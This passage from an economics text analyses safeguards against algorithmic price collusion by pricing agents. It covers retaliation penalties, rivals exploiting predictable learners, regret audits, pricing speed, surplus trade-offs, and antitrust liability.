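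The German petrol stations fit this pattern, since margins in two-station postcodes rose only where both stations had adopted pricing software. A station without pricing software differs from one with a safeguarded agent, but the comparison suggests that one seller who doesn't adopt the software can keep a small market competitive. Both sellers then forgo the higher margin.

Nobody has shown how a penalty on retaliation works when only one firm uses it. Sivachandran and Paleja gave the penalty to every agent in each market they tested. Garra's formula for penalizing high prices likewise applied to both firms.

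The retaliation penalty could be expensive for a firm if its rivals don't adopt it too, because a penalised agent may not respond to a rival's price cut. If the agent is still charging 1.925, a rival without the penalty can keep undercutting it at 1.66, and the penalised firm earns about 40 percent less until its agent responds. An agent that has already settled at the Nash price is safe, because its rival can't earn more by charging any other price. Before releasing a penalised agent, a firm should therefore train and test it against rivals that have no penalty, and check that it reaches a low price.

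A seller can earn a good profit when its rival charges more. Sivachandran and Paleja also trained agents under one of Johnson and colleagues' marketplace rules, which gives cheaper sellers more prominence, and then moved them to the ordinary duopoly. One agent charged 1.45 on average and the other 1.72. At those prices, the cheaper seller would earn 0.309 and the other 0.167.

### How a rival can lead a safeguarded seller to higher prices

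A rival can exploit an agent that always finds the most profitable price against it, because the agent is predictable. Suppose B knows that A's agent will settle on the best response to whatever B charges. If B commits to a single price, its most profitable choice is about 1.64, and A's agent then charges about 1.54. B earns 0.237, 6 percent more than at the Nash price, and A earns 0.293, 31 percent more. Neither firm threatens the other, and buyers pay for both gains. *Beyond Human Intervention* uses the term "adversarial collusion" for cases like this, where one firm exploits regularities in its competitors' algorithms and all firms profit.

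The effect can be much larger in other markets, as Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) prove in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*. In their simplest market, production costs nothing, the cheaper seller gets the customer, and every customer will pay up to 1. Competition should push the price almost to zero. One seller uses a learning algorithm with low regret. Its rival ignores everything the learner does and draws each price from the same random distribution. If prices are continuous, the rival's strategy works as follows:

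1. The rival charges 1 with probability $1/e$, or about 37 percent. Otherwise it picks a price between 0.37 and 1, so that the chance of its price being at least $p$ is $0.37/p$.
2. If the learner charges $p$, it makes a sale with probability $0.37/p$ and therefore earns 0.37 on average, whichever price in that range it chooses.
3. The rival puts slightly more weight on its top price. A price just below 1 is now the learner's best choice, and the learner settles there.
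4. The learner sells at nearly 1 in 37 percent of rounds. In the rest, the rival sells at its lower prices, which average 0.58. Each seller earns about 0.37 per round, and buyers pay about 0.74 on average.

The rival could use another value $v$ in place of 0.37. The learner would then earn $v$, and the rival would earn

$$\int_v^1 p\cdot\frac{v}{p^2}\,dp = v\ln\frac{1}{v}$$

which is highest at $v = 1/e$. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found nearly the same profits numerically for grids of up to 200 prices. The rival doesn't even need a careful design. If it draws prices evenly between 0 and 1, the learner settles at 0.50 and buyers pay 0.375 on average.

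The learner here can have low calibrated regret, the strictest standard discussed so far. If it does, and the rival uses its best distribution, neither seller can gain noticeably by switching to another algorithm. Similar results hold for logit demand if customers are sensitive enough to price. In all of these markets, however, customers always buy from someone, so the results probably exaggerate how far a rival can raise prices when customers can buy nothing, as in the standard duopoly.

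Researchers disagree about whether this is collusion. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that the definition of collusion may need to include strategies without threats. Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, replies that collusion requires at least two complicit parties, and that the learner only does what any good pricing algorithm would do when demand is stable. Hartline's reading is more reassuring for a firm with a safeguarded agent, because only the rival behaves non-competitively, but customers pay the same under either definition. Hartline also concludes that rules must cover both manipulative sellers and those that price naively.

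Rivals have another way to manipulate agents that keep only external regret low. Hartline and colleagues study "mean-based" algorithms, such as follow-the-perturbed-leader, which rarely charge a price once its total past profit has fallen well behind that of another price. Because these algorithms weigh old periods as much as recent ones, they are slow to abandon a price that used to do well, and a rival can time its own price changes to exploit the delay.

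Because of this delay, both sellers in the researchers' example can pass an audit of external regret. Demand in that market is stable, and the rival keeps both sellers' prices above the competitive level in a substantial share of rounds, so both earn more than they would in competition.

Calibrated regret is the standard that protects against this manipulation. If an agent keeps its calibrated regret low, a rival can do essentially no better than draw its prices from one fixed distribution, so it gains essentially nothing by changing its strategy over time. The rival can still commit to high prices, as in the example above, but it would then fail a calibrated-regret audit itself. A firm that expects sophisticated rivals should therefore choose an algorithm that minimises internal regret, even though some mean-based algorithms also avoid dominated prices.

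### Firms that change prices at different speeds

A firm that changes its prices once a week while its rival changes them hourly is committed to each price for a week, even if it isn't planning to manipulate anyone. Brown and MacKay, who studied online sellers of over-the-counter medicines in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, argue that this difference in speed is enough to raise prices. The slow firm has less to gain from a low price because it expects the fast firm to respond before its own next price change.

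In the standard duopoly, this leads to the same prices as deliberate commitment. The slow firm charges about 1.64 and the fast one about 1.54. Both earn more than they would at the Nash price, and the fast firm earns more than the slow one.

Slowing down an agent is a poor safeguard if rivals remain fast. Shortening its planning horizon to a single week doesn't help, because the rival responds within that week, which affects the profit the agent learns from. The firm can instead evaluate possible prices against those its rival actually charged each hour, as a regret calculation does. It could also let its agent change prices as often as its rival's does, although faster responses can make it easier for an agent with a long horizon to retaliate.

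### Private and social costs

A firm's lost profit is not the same as a loss to society. In the standard duopoly, buyers' surplus, the value that customers get beyond what they pay, is

$$CS = \mu\ln\!\left(e^{(a-p_1)/\mu}+e^{(a-p_2)/\mu}+e^{a_0/\mu}\right)$$

| Market | Firms' total profit | Buyers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.925 (monopoly) | 0.675 | 0.327 | 1.002 |
| Both charge 1.473 (Nash) | 0.446 | 0.715 | 1.161 |
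| Both charge 1.00 (unit cost) | 0 | 1.176 | 1.176 |
| Only one seller remains and charges 1.80 | 0.552 | 0.291 | 0.843 |

When prices fall from the monopoly level to the Nash level, the firms lose 0.229 and buyers gain 0.388. Most of the buyers' gain is a transfer from the firms. The remaining 0.159 is new value, because more customers buy the product at a price below what it is worth to them.

Safeguards can also reduce total surplus. If a firm charges random prices in 15 percent of periods, as a regret audit might require, total surplus falls by about 0.006 per period when the rival charges the Nash price. The loss from responding slowly to demand is even smaller in this market, averaging less than 0.001 if both firms' prices miss the Nash price by 0.05, too high as often as too low. Both losses are small next to the 0.159 that society gains if the safeguard brings prices down from the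 monopoly level, but they have no offsetting benefit if prices were already competitive.

Prices below the Nash level are harder to judge. Total surplus is highest when price equals unit cost, so a modest drop below Nash does no harm in this model. But a firm that earns nothing above its unit cost can't pay its rent or salaries. If it closes, the remaining seller charges about 1.80, and buyers are worse off than they would be with two firms charging the monopoly price. An instruction that keeps prices near cost could therefore eventually hurt buyers.

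The standard duopoly model also has no limits on capacity, so it understates the cost of slow pricing for hotels and airlines. If a hotel sells its last room to a guest who values it at 100 and then turns away one who values it at 250, 150 of value is lost. Safeguards for these firms should leave the agent free to respond to stock and demand.

There is little evidence on how much pricing software improves efficiency in practice. The flat margins at German petrol stations without a local competitor suggest the gain was small in that market, although margins don't show every benefit, such as time saved by staff.

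The loss to society also depends on how much a rule prohibits. Hartline and colleagues object to San Francisco's ban on algorithmic rent-setting because it also excludes programs that promote competition. In their earlier proposal, they argue that society loses nothing by forbidding only the algorithms that fail a regret audit. That is plausible for a large online seller that can produce enough data to pass. But a small seller may lack that data and have to give up a useful program whose prices are competitive.

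### Reasons to adopt a safeguard anyway

Liability gives a firm the clearest financial reason to adopt a safeguard. At the monopoly price in the standard duopoly, each firm overcharges its customers a total of 0.165 per period and gains 0.115 in profit. If courts made the firm repay exactly the overcharge, it would do better to give up the high price once its chance of having to repay exceeded 69 percent. American law triples damages in private antitrust suits, which lowers that threshold to 23 percent, before legal fees.

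The risk is probably much smaller for a firm that runs its own agent on its own data and public prices. If a firm's supplier pools competitors' confidential data, changing the data or the supplier may remove most of the risk without forcing the firm to lower its prices.

Credit for a good compliance programme is worth less, since it matters only once prosecutors are considering a case. Reputation may matter to a firm with regular customers, but none of these experiments measures it. Even when customers see a low price, they can't easily tell whether an agent is competing.

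Tests and audits can also pay for themselves by finding mistakes, such as profitable price changes the agent missed or prices above the monopoly level. So firms will probably accept tests more readily than penalties or caps that reduce profit.

### Agreeing on safeguards with competitors

If both firms adopt a safeguard together, neither has to worry that the other's high prices will lead its own agent to raise prices. But each still earns 0.115 less per period than it would at the monopoly price. Competitors therefore have little financial reason to agree on a safeguard that works, and customers have reason to doubt an industry standard that every seller welcomes.

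Competitors who agree on safeguards also create an agreement, which is the legal element that tacit collusion lacks. American courts treat some agreements, including price fixing, as illegal without examining their effects, and judge others by whether they restrain trade unreasonably. In *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), the US Supreme Court applied the stricter rule even to an agreement on maximum prices. Competitors should therefore not agree on a price cap, a fallback margin or a schedule for price changes, even if they intend to keep prices low.

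Firms have more freedom to share methods that leave every pricing decision to the individual firm, such as a definition of regret, a log format or a test procedure. Chassang and Ortner propose another such method, a "pricing wrapper", which is a monitoring program that a seller attaches to its own algorithm so that the combination has low regret. The wrapper doesn't prescribe a common price, and firms could use it without exchanging data. A shared method is still an agreement, so its effect on competition matters. An independent body could develop the method, let each firm decide alone whether to use it, and keep each firm's test results from the others.

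Joint adoption might also take a long time to lower prices. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that two mean-based learners reach competitive prices in their simplest market, but the time within which the proof guarantees this grows with $k^{3k}$, where $k$ is the number of permitted prices. With 20 prices, that factor is about $10^{78}$. Nisan and Zerah's simulations are far more encouraging, with agents settling at the Nash price within a million periods.

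A firm can avoid the problem of agreement by adopting a safeguard on its own and publishing the standard it follows. It should keep the agent's exact pricing rule private, because a rival that knows the rule can set its own price to make the agent raise prices. If the rule includes a response to price cuts, publishing it could also act as a threat to rivals considering a cut.
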